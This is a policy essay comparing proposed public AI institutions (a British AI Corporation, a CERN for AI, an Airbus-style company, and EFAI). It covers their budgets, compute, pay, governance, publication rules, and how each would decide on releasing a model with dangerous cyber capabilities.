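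Third, like the Centre for Future Generations, they see an unmet demand for reliable AI. They think countries with strong data protection and courts might be better placed to supply it. Some hospitals and manufacturers are surely waiting for such tools, but many large organisations already buy the existing models. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A public model would have to be noticeably more reliable than the existing ones, and the companies that make those have a strong incentive to improve them.

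Some of the blueprint's figures are also out of date. It projected that the leading training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028, using the older growth rate of 2.4. Epoch AI's current rate, applied to the same starting point, gives about $21 billion. The blueprint also assumed that five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each would exist by 2027. The first sites are now due in mid-2028 at the earliest, and all seven together need only 220,000 H100 equivalents to open.

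Abecassis and colleagues say that, after catching up, the partnership would probably need "significantly more investments" to stay near the frontier as it advances. They add that it would still produce skilled researchers, datasets and better public services if it fell short. That is a reasonable case for a partnership, but a weaker claim than their thesis that middle powers can feasibly produce frontier models.

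### Why new ideas also need chips

Juijn and colleagues think scale isn't sufficient but "sure seems necessary". One of their examples is GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model that performed about as well as the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price. OpenAI had to build larger models before it could make such an efficient small one, so the low price isn't evidence that development is cheap.

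Research uses a lot of computing too. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to the final training runs. So a laboratory that gives up on matching the largest models still needs many chips to test its ideas. It also needs to retest the promising ones on larger models, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

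By early 2025, after DeepSeek's success, Petropoulos and colleagues were arguing that the best-funded developer wouldn't necessarily win, but they kept the Centre's budget of €30–35 billion. The two views are compatible, since a small team can discover a better method and still lack the chips to make the best model with it, and EFAI could well end up in that position.

### Where next year's money comes from

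The companies can keep increasing their spending because their income has grown even faster. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI’s most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. The companies can also raise money from investors. Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70–78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale would raise $56–63 billion, well above the whole three-year cost of the Centre's CERN for AI.

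None of the public designs has an income that grows like this:

- **Product revenue** would fund the British AI Corporation, the Airbus-style company and part of the Centre's plan. It could in principle grow as fast as costs, but only if people chose the public model over better-funded ones. Competition is also pushing prices down. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.
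- **Treaty contributions** like CERN's are the steadiest source. But governments rarely raise them much faster than their economies grow. A budget that grew 3% a year would be 9% larger after three years, while frontier training would cost 43 times as much.
- **Repayable loans** would have to grow with every model. If a first model cost $2 billion, the next one a year later would cost $7 billion, so a government would have to lend far more before it knew whether the first loan would be repaid.
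- **EU budget lines** last seven years, which gives researchers some security. But governments are deciding now how much to spend in 2034, when nobody can know what a useful amount of computing will cost.
- **Private pledges** provide EFAI's €160 million a year. They are fixed until 2031, and then the partners can stop paying.

Long commitments do have the advantage of a lower price for compute. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5 billion of compute that it had rented at short notice, at a much higher price than under its multi-year contracts. A public body that had to wait for its budget every year would often pay short-notice prices too. EFAI's five-year promise of computing time protects it from this.

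A steady income would also be more valuable if the AI boom ended. Anthropic has signed about $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, on the expectation that its sales will keep growing. If sales stop growing, chips could become much cheaper and good researchers easier to hire. A public body with guaranteed funding could then buy and hire while companies were cutting back. A public body would be unwise to plan on this, but the possibility is a reason to keep some of its budget in reserve.

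### Pay and recruitment

By May 2026, Anthropic was earning roughly $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million. A company with that much revenue can pay a top researcher several million dollars a year and still make money. Much of that pay comes as shares. Juijn and colleagues reported in 2024 that companies such as Google DeepMind were offering leading researchers millions in equity to leave their jobs. EFAI, as a non-profit, has no shares to give. Its nearest substitute is the chance to found a start-up, which might be worth much more but usually ends up worth nothing.

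A large public body could afford to compete for a small number of leading researchers. Paying 100 of them €5 million each would cost €500 million a year, which is about 5% of the Centre's annual budget but three times EFAI's annual private funding. For the Centre, the obstacle is mostly political, because few ministers want to defend such salaries.

EFAI doesn't have to outbid its rivals for every researcher, however. Juijn and colleagues report that 71% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe stay there to work and just over 13% leave for the United States, though they suspect that the very best leave more often. Abecassis and colleagues write that many researchers dislike the secrecy of the large companies and might accept lower pay to work openly.

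Those researchers would still want enough chips to do their work. At the start of 2026, Anthropic had the equivalent of about 290 H100s per employee, including those that served customers. The Centre's institution would have about 300 per employee, and EFAI would have around 36 if it employed 320 people. EFAI's figure is about an eighth of Anthropic's, a much smaller gap than the one in total computing. EFAI could narrow the gap further by hiring fewer people, which may be a better use of its money than trying to look like a large laboratory.

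### What each budget could achieve

| Budget | Frontier model | Good open-weight model | Safety research | Public services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Corporation | No | Only by adapting someone else's | A little | Yes, if users or ministries cover running costs |
| EFAI | No | Yes, but probably more than a year behind | Yes | Only small trials |
| Airbus-style company, with $2 billion for a model | Perhaps once | Yes | Some | Yes, if member countries pay to run them |
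| The Centre's CERN for AI | Perhaps for one generation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leicht's frontier project | Possible, but not certain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Centre's plan comes closest to keeping up. If its 400,000 chips were running today, a 100-day training run on all of them could use about 3 × 10^27 operations. That is six times as many as were used to train Grok 4, and not far below the frontier trend for late 2026. A year later the trend would be five times higher. To stay at the frontier, governments would have to replace or greatly expand the machines almost as soon as they had paid for them.

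A good open-weight model is much more affordable. If the main training run for Apertus took three months on 4,096 chips, it used about 9 million GPU-hours. EFAI could repeat that run eleven times a year, or train a considerably larger model and keep most of its hours for research. Whether training one would be worthwhile depends on which models companies keep releasing for free.

Safety research needs even less, at least when researchers can study open-weight models. EFAI would have ample computing for interpretability work, or for training small models with deliberate faults to test whether auditors find them. More money wouldn't by itself buy access to the newest closed models.

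For public services, the cost of running the model soon matters more than the cost of making it. OpenAI was serving about a billion users with roughly half of its 1.74 million H100 equivalents, or about 870 for every million users. At that rate, a public chatbot with 10 million users would need 8,700 chips, three-quarters of EFAI's allocation. At €2 an hour each, they would cost about €150 million a year, or €15 per user. A small model used mostly for short questions would be far cheaper, since OpenAI's figure includes heavy use by businesses. A government could reasonably pay either amount for a service that people used. The cost of running a model of fixed quality should also fall each year, unlike the cost of a frontier model.

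## Who controls the body and what it may publish

Even with enough money for a good model, a public AI body would need someone to direct the work and decide who gets the result. Ministers can influence the BBC, CERN, Airbus and Galileo even where the law protects their managers, and they could influence an AI body too. The body might also build a model too dangerous to give away, which would conflict with any promise of openness it had made.

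### Choosing and removing the leaders

The BBC's board appoints the director-general, and the government appoints the chair and four other board members. So ministers can't sack a director-general themselves, but they choose several of the people who can. Richard Sharp, whom Boris Johnson's government had appointed as chair, resigned in 2023 after an inquiry found that he hadn't disclosed his involvement in talks about a personal loan to Johnson. In a Chatham House essay, Jackson proposes a charter and start-up money to keep the British AI Corporation (BAIC) independent, but doesn't say who would appoint its head, which could matter just as much.

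At CERN, 17 of the 25 member states have to agree before the Council can appoint or dismiss a director-general. A single government can still threaten to leave, and the others will probably listen if it pays a fifth of the budget, as Germany does.

The Centre for Future Generations would have political representatives of the member countries appoint, and if necessary replace, the head of its proposed CERN for AI. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that this invites interference, and cite the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council as bodies that have suffered from it. They would also require a supermajority of the board to approve each country's representative. This might keep out someone who only wanted to obstruct, but it would also let other governments reject an elected government's choice. The Centre's later advice on the Frontier AI Initiative recommends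 a mix of technical and political people in the governing bodies, so it may now be less committed to a purely political board.

At Airbus, a reform agreed in 2012 ended the main shareholders' right to choose directors and block big decisions. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* proposes similar independence for the frontier project from the start. The project would be structured like a private AI company and have as much autonomy as possible, with one "czar" from each country. That would allow quick decisions, but it is very little supervision for a company that would spend $125 billion of mostly public money a year.

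Under EU law, an assembly of the members will appoint EFAI's director. The Commission has no vote in such an assembly, but it can veto decisions about work funded by centrally managed EU programmes. Petropoulos and colleagues would let companies advise but not take part in decisions, and EFAI could adopt the same rule. Its founders could also collect several years of funding from AMD and Schwarz Digits in advance, which would make it harder for the two companies to use that funding to apply pressure.

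### Votes and contracts

Galileo's Joint Undertaking shows the risk of requiring unanimity. Its board decided everything by consensus and couldn't control one of its own members. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a weighted supermajority for major decisions and leave the founders to negotiate the threshold. They note that EuroHPC and the European Investment Bank use similar rules for some decisions.

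How votes are weighted could matter as much as the threshold for approval. If a body weighted votes entirely by money, using CERN's current contributions, and required a two-thirds majority, two countries could block any decision. Germany and the UK could do so with 35.5% of the vote, and Germany and France with 33.4%, but the UK and France couldn't. With one vote per country, blocking a decision would take nine of the 25 members, which could be the nine smallest contributors. The Centre's proposal would fall between the two, because it weights votes only partly by investment.

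The Centre also suggests giving the Commission a casting vote. This would help with ordinary decisions but rarely affect major ones, since a tied vote is well short of a supermajority. For strategic changes, such as admitting more countries, Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that both the full membership and the founders might have to approve them by supermajority. The founders could then protect the original mission, though countries that joined later might resent paying for a body they could never fully control.

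Contracts cause a different kind of dispute. When CERN buys supplies, the lowest bid sometimes comes from a country that already gets plenty of its contracts. A bidder from a country that gets too few may then match that bid, provided its own was within 20% of it. For example, a company that bid 11 million francs could win by coming down to a competitor's 10 million. CERN pays the lowest price either way, and over time the contracts spread across more countries. This is much better than choosing subcontractors by nationality, which partly caused Galileo's delays.

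An AI body could use the same rule for buildings, cooling or electrical equipment. It wouldn't help with research, because research plans aren't interchangeable the way cooling systems are. Petropoulos and colleagues fear that countries with influence over research funding would favour projects that helped their own industries. The Airbus-style company would have no permanent national quotas, but its members would still have to agree which laboratory did the pre-training. A director with the power to make that choice, and a published explanation for each large award, would probably be the best protection.

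### Answering to the public

Jackson wants the BAIC to make its decisions openly and admit its mistakes, but doesn't describe a procedure for either. The BBC's outside checks include a regulator, parliamentary committees and an auditor. People can also request documents under freedom of information law, but the BBC doesn't have to release material it holds for journalism, art or literature. A public AI body would need a similar exception for security, and someone outside it should be able to check whether it uses the exception honestly.

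Reformers disagree about how to make the BBC more accountable. The British Broadcasting Challenge wants a permanent charter to strengthen its independence, according to CAMRI's *Jean Seaton, Steven Barnett contribute to proposal for BBC reform* (2026). Common Wealth's *Our Mutual Friend* proposes a mutual BBC, in which the public could hold managers to account and help set strategy. A permanent charter would protect the BBC from ministers but remove a regular occasion for reviewing its work. A mutual would give the public more say between reviews and seems more useful for an AI body, whose mission may need to change every few years. But most members would know little about how a model is trained, and a small organised group could win low-turnout votes.

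Elliot Jones suggests asking a representative sample of people, which would avoid that problem. Such a panel could decide, for instance, whether a public chatbot should give medical advice. It would be poorly suited to deciding on a model with military uses, because its members couldn't see most of the evidence.

The public has less direct control over a treaty organisation. Voters can replace their own government, but that government may have only one vote in 25. CERN also has legal immunity in its member states. If a treaty laboratory for AI had similar immunity, a company that lost money because of the laboratory's model might find it hard to sue. The founders would need to waive immunity for such cases or set up a way to pay compensation.

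Petropoulos and colleagues argue that public bodies often check small expenses in great detail while nobody has to explain why a large programme started. They want public progress reports, protection for whistleblowers, and disclosure of what models can do, including those still in training. Staff who hid information without a security reason could lose their programme. But the board of governments at the top would have no formal external oversight. The Centre relies instead on its obligation to serve citizens. This is a weak safeguard because the board would make the most important decisions and could keep its reasons secret.

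Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) points out that EU AI policy increasingly relies on investments and partnerships, which are less transparent than legislation and harder to scrutinise. The public, for example, learned of EFAI only after the main partners had agreed. EFAI's legal form should help somewhat, because EU law requires a digital infrastructure consortium to publish its assembly's decisions within 15 days. However, the director may take many of the important decisions alone, and the requirement doesn't cover those.

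When an institution fails, its leaders often lose their jobs before anything else changes. The BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, resigned in November 2025 after criticism of how a programme had edited a speech by Donald Trump. The heads of Airbus and its parent company resigned in 2006 over the A380's delays. Both failures were easy to see, but an AI laboratory could fall two years behind and still publish respectable papers. Its founders should therefore commission regular outside comparisons of its models with those of other laboratories.

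### Owning a developer and regulating its competitors

A government with its own AI developer would also make the rules for that developer's competitors. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats closeness between developing and regulating AI as an advantage. The institute's proposed national laboratory, Sentinel, would research and test safe AI and become the "brain" of a British and an international regulator. According to the post, regulators will have to keep doing research because nobody yet knows how to control advanced AI.

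This is right about expertise, but it doesn't follow that the same organisation should both build models for the public and judge them. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that promotion came first. Britain had a milder version of the problem with the BBC Trust, on which Diane Coyle served. The Trust oversaw the BBC and also regulated it until the 2017 charter moved regulation to Ofcom.

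The EU already has this conflict, because the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and is also one of EFAI's sponsors. If EFAI released a model with a safety problem, the Commission would have to investigate a project it had helped to launch. A fine would do little, because the money would mostly move from one public account to another or come out of the research budget. American companies could also claim that any action against them was meant to help EFAI. This claim would often be unfair, but the Commission would find it hard to disprove.

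Galileo provides a partial model for independent oversight. A separate Security Accreditation Board, with representatives of the EU countries, decides whether the system is secure enough to operate, and the people who run the satellites can't overrule it. A similar regulator could judge public AI models, ideally with members who had no part in funding the laboratory. It could still borrow researchers from the laboratory for a year or two, as long as they stayed out of cases about the laboratory's models or its direct competitors.

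### How much to publish

CERN has a duty to publish its results, but its large experiments release much of their detailed data about five years after collecting it, partly so that the teams who built the detectors can use it first. CERN has kept its reputation for openness despite this delay.

An AI laboratory has more separate things to publish than a physics laboratory does:

- its research methods and code;
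- the training data, or a description of it;
- the results of safety tests;
- the model's weights.

The laboratory can publish one part of a model without publishing the rest. The weights are the most useful part to people who want to build products, and also the most dangerous if the model has harmful skills. The laboratory can't recall the weights after publishing them, and a user can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

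Christian Cyron and Jenia Jitsev, researchers at German national laboratories, argue for open frontier models in the Helmholtz Association's *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*. They accept that using foreign open-weight models is legitimate and important. But developers decide whether to publish the weights for each new release, and politicians can stop them from doing so. Cyron and Jitsev also see no evidence yet that anyone can adapt an older open model to match the next generation. If Europe lost access to new models, it could therefore fall behind in every field at once.

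Cyron and Jitsev's second argument is that people need to have built frontier models themselves to assess their risks thoroughly. A model's behaviour depends heavily on its training data and methods, and researchers can learn very little about these from the weights. Cyron and Jitsev expect frontier models to be deeply embedded in public administration by the 2030s, and consider a thorough assessment part of the state's duty of care.

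I think these are better arguments for building frontier models than for publishing them.

 

The ability to train its own models would protect Europe from a cut-off, whether or not it gave them away. Outside assessors could examine the data and methods under a confidentiality agreement. Cyron and Jitsev's third reason even favours withholding models, since one advantage they see in building frontier models is that developers can withhold them for as long as they wish.

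The stronger reasons for publishing are that taxpayers have paid for the work, that thousands of outside researchers will find faults a small team misses, and that a published model can't disappear if a government changes its mind. These are good reasons to publish most models, but they are much weaker for a model that can do serious damage, because attackers could download it too.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes restricting access to models as they become more dangerous. Juijn and colleagues first recommended this adaptive approach to open source, and Petropoulos and colleagues divided it into three stages. The institution would publish the weights of its early models. If later models were too risky to publish, it would license their weights to approved companies in return for programme funding. It would keep the weights of extremely dangerous models and let customers use those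 models only through its own service.

The order makes sense, but financial incentives could distort how it is applied. Licences and a paid service bring in income, while free publication does not. The Centre expects that the service could earn more than the research programmes cost, so managers short of money would have a reason to judge a model too dangerous to publish. An outside body should therefore decide which stage applies, or at least publish its own opinion.

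### Whether a public laboratory would slow the race

Companies often release models quickly because a competitor is about to release one. The Centre for Future Generations thinks a public-private non-profit could avoid this pressure to "release or perish" and spend longer on reliability. Petropoulos and colleagues also hope that the non-profit's safety rules would set an example and start "a race to the top".

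But governments compete too. The Centre's own advice on the Frontier AI Initiative calls urgent action the only way to avoid missing the opportunity, and Cyron and Jitsev describe losing access as an existential risk. Leicht would present the frontier project to treasuries as something like a warplane, which a country buys in order to have one. A director who had received billions on those grounds would find it hard to tell ministers that the next model needed six more months of testing.

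The effect probably depends on size. EFAI has too little computing power to worry the leading companies, so it is unlikely to speed them up much. A project on Leicht's scale would add another serious competitor, and the US government might respond by pushing its own companies to go faster. But it could also give middle powers enough bargaining power to negotiate a shared limit on development, though they would have to be willing to slow their own project too.

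Publishing could also affect the race between AI companies. A column in the Dhaka Courier describes the Airbus-style laboratory as pre-training a family of open-source base models. Other developers could build on these instead of training their own, which would save money and might reduce the number of companies racing. But the leading companies could also move faster to stay ahead of the free models. It's hard to say which effect would be larger, but any new training method the laboratory published would also be available to the leading companies, which have the most chips to use it with.

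### A model that can break into computers

A capable public laboratory would face decisions about release that a private company has already had to make. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, and they were to use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding them. Fable, the public version released in June, had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

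Suppose a public body trained a model like this, and its testers found that it could break into hospital and power grid software. None of the proposals has a complete procedure for this case, so the table fills the gaps with the older institutions' rules.

| Design | Who decides on release | By what vote | Who would hear first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC-style corporation | The chief executive, or the board in a serious case | Simple majority of the board | Ministers and the national cyber security agency |
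| CERN-style research centre | The Council | 13 of 25 states to interpret the duty to publish, all 25 to change it | All member governments |
| The Centre's CERN for AI | The board of governments, with advice from experts | Weighted supermajority, threshold not set | The directors and the Scaling and Deployment Board |
| Airbus-style company | The company's board | Probably a majority of directors | The national entities waiting to adapt the model |
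| Galileo-style agency | The developer that rented the chips | None, unless the agency wants to host the model | Perhaps nobody outside the developer |
| EFAI | The director or the assembly of members | Not yet set, but EU countries hold most of the votes | Probably the seven governments and the Commission |

The CERN-style centre would have the most trouble withholding a model's weights. A majority of the Council could decide that a paper about the model counted as the "result" and withhold the weights on that basis. If some members disagreed, the centre would need to amend its convention, which last took CERN just over three years. Meanwhile, up to 50 delegates would know about the model. The founders could avoid this by writing a narrow security exception into the treaty at the start.

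In the Airbus-style company, the national entities need the weights to adapt the model, but giving all ten a copy before testing had finished would create ten more places to steal it from. The company should test each model fully before sharing it with anyone, including its owners. A Galileo-style agency might not find out what models trained on its chips can do, so it would have to make safety testing and reporting a condition of renting large numbers of chips. The AI Act helps a little by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 operations in training, but the notice only shows how large the model is.

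In most of these designs, the default when members disagree would also matter. Under the Centre's rules, a release needs approval, so a blocking minority could keep the model private. If withholding it required a supermajority, the same minority could force its release. Requiring approval is clearly safer, since the body can always publish later. It would be sensible to let the director or a security officer stop a release immediately, and to require a larger vote to go ahead. A deadline for reviewing each refusal would prevent one nervous government from keeping a harmless model private for years.

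Governments already have emergency powers over some of these institutions. British ministers can order the BBC not to broadcast something, and between 1988 and 1994 they used this power to keep the voices of Sinn Féin's representatives off the air. For Galileo, EU governments decide together how to respond to a security threat, but the EU's foreign policy chief can give provisional instructions if there isn't time for a joint decision. In an emergency, letting one official act provisionally would suit a multinational AI body better than waiting for a vote of all its members, provided that the governments reviewed the decision soon afterwards.

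If the body withheld the model, it would still have to decide who could use it for defence. It could promise access to its members' agencies in advance, sparing them the months of negotiation that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, went through over Mythos. It would then have to choose which hospitals and grid operators came next, and each of the ten governments would have its own preferences. Flaws in widely used software affect non-members too, so the body should tell the software's makers, wherever they are, and give them time to fix the flaws before it publishes details.

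If other leading developers reached the same ability about seven months later, and open-weight models followed about four months after that, attackers could download a similar model within a year. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the body should treat secrecy as a way to gain time for repairs.

Some of the governments that own the laboratory might prefer to leave software flaws unrepaired, because intelligence agencies use unknown flaws to spy on other countries. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, which spies this way. Such a government could ask the laboratory to keep a useful flaw secret. A ban like CERN's on work for military requirements would give the director a legal reason to refuse, but none of the AI proposals that include security work has an equally clear rule.
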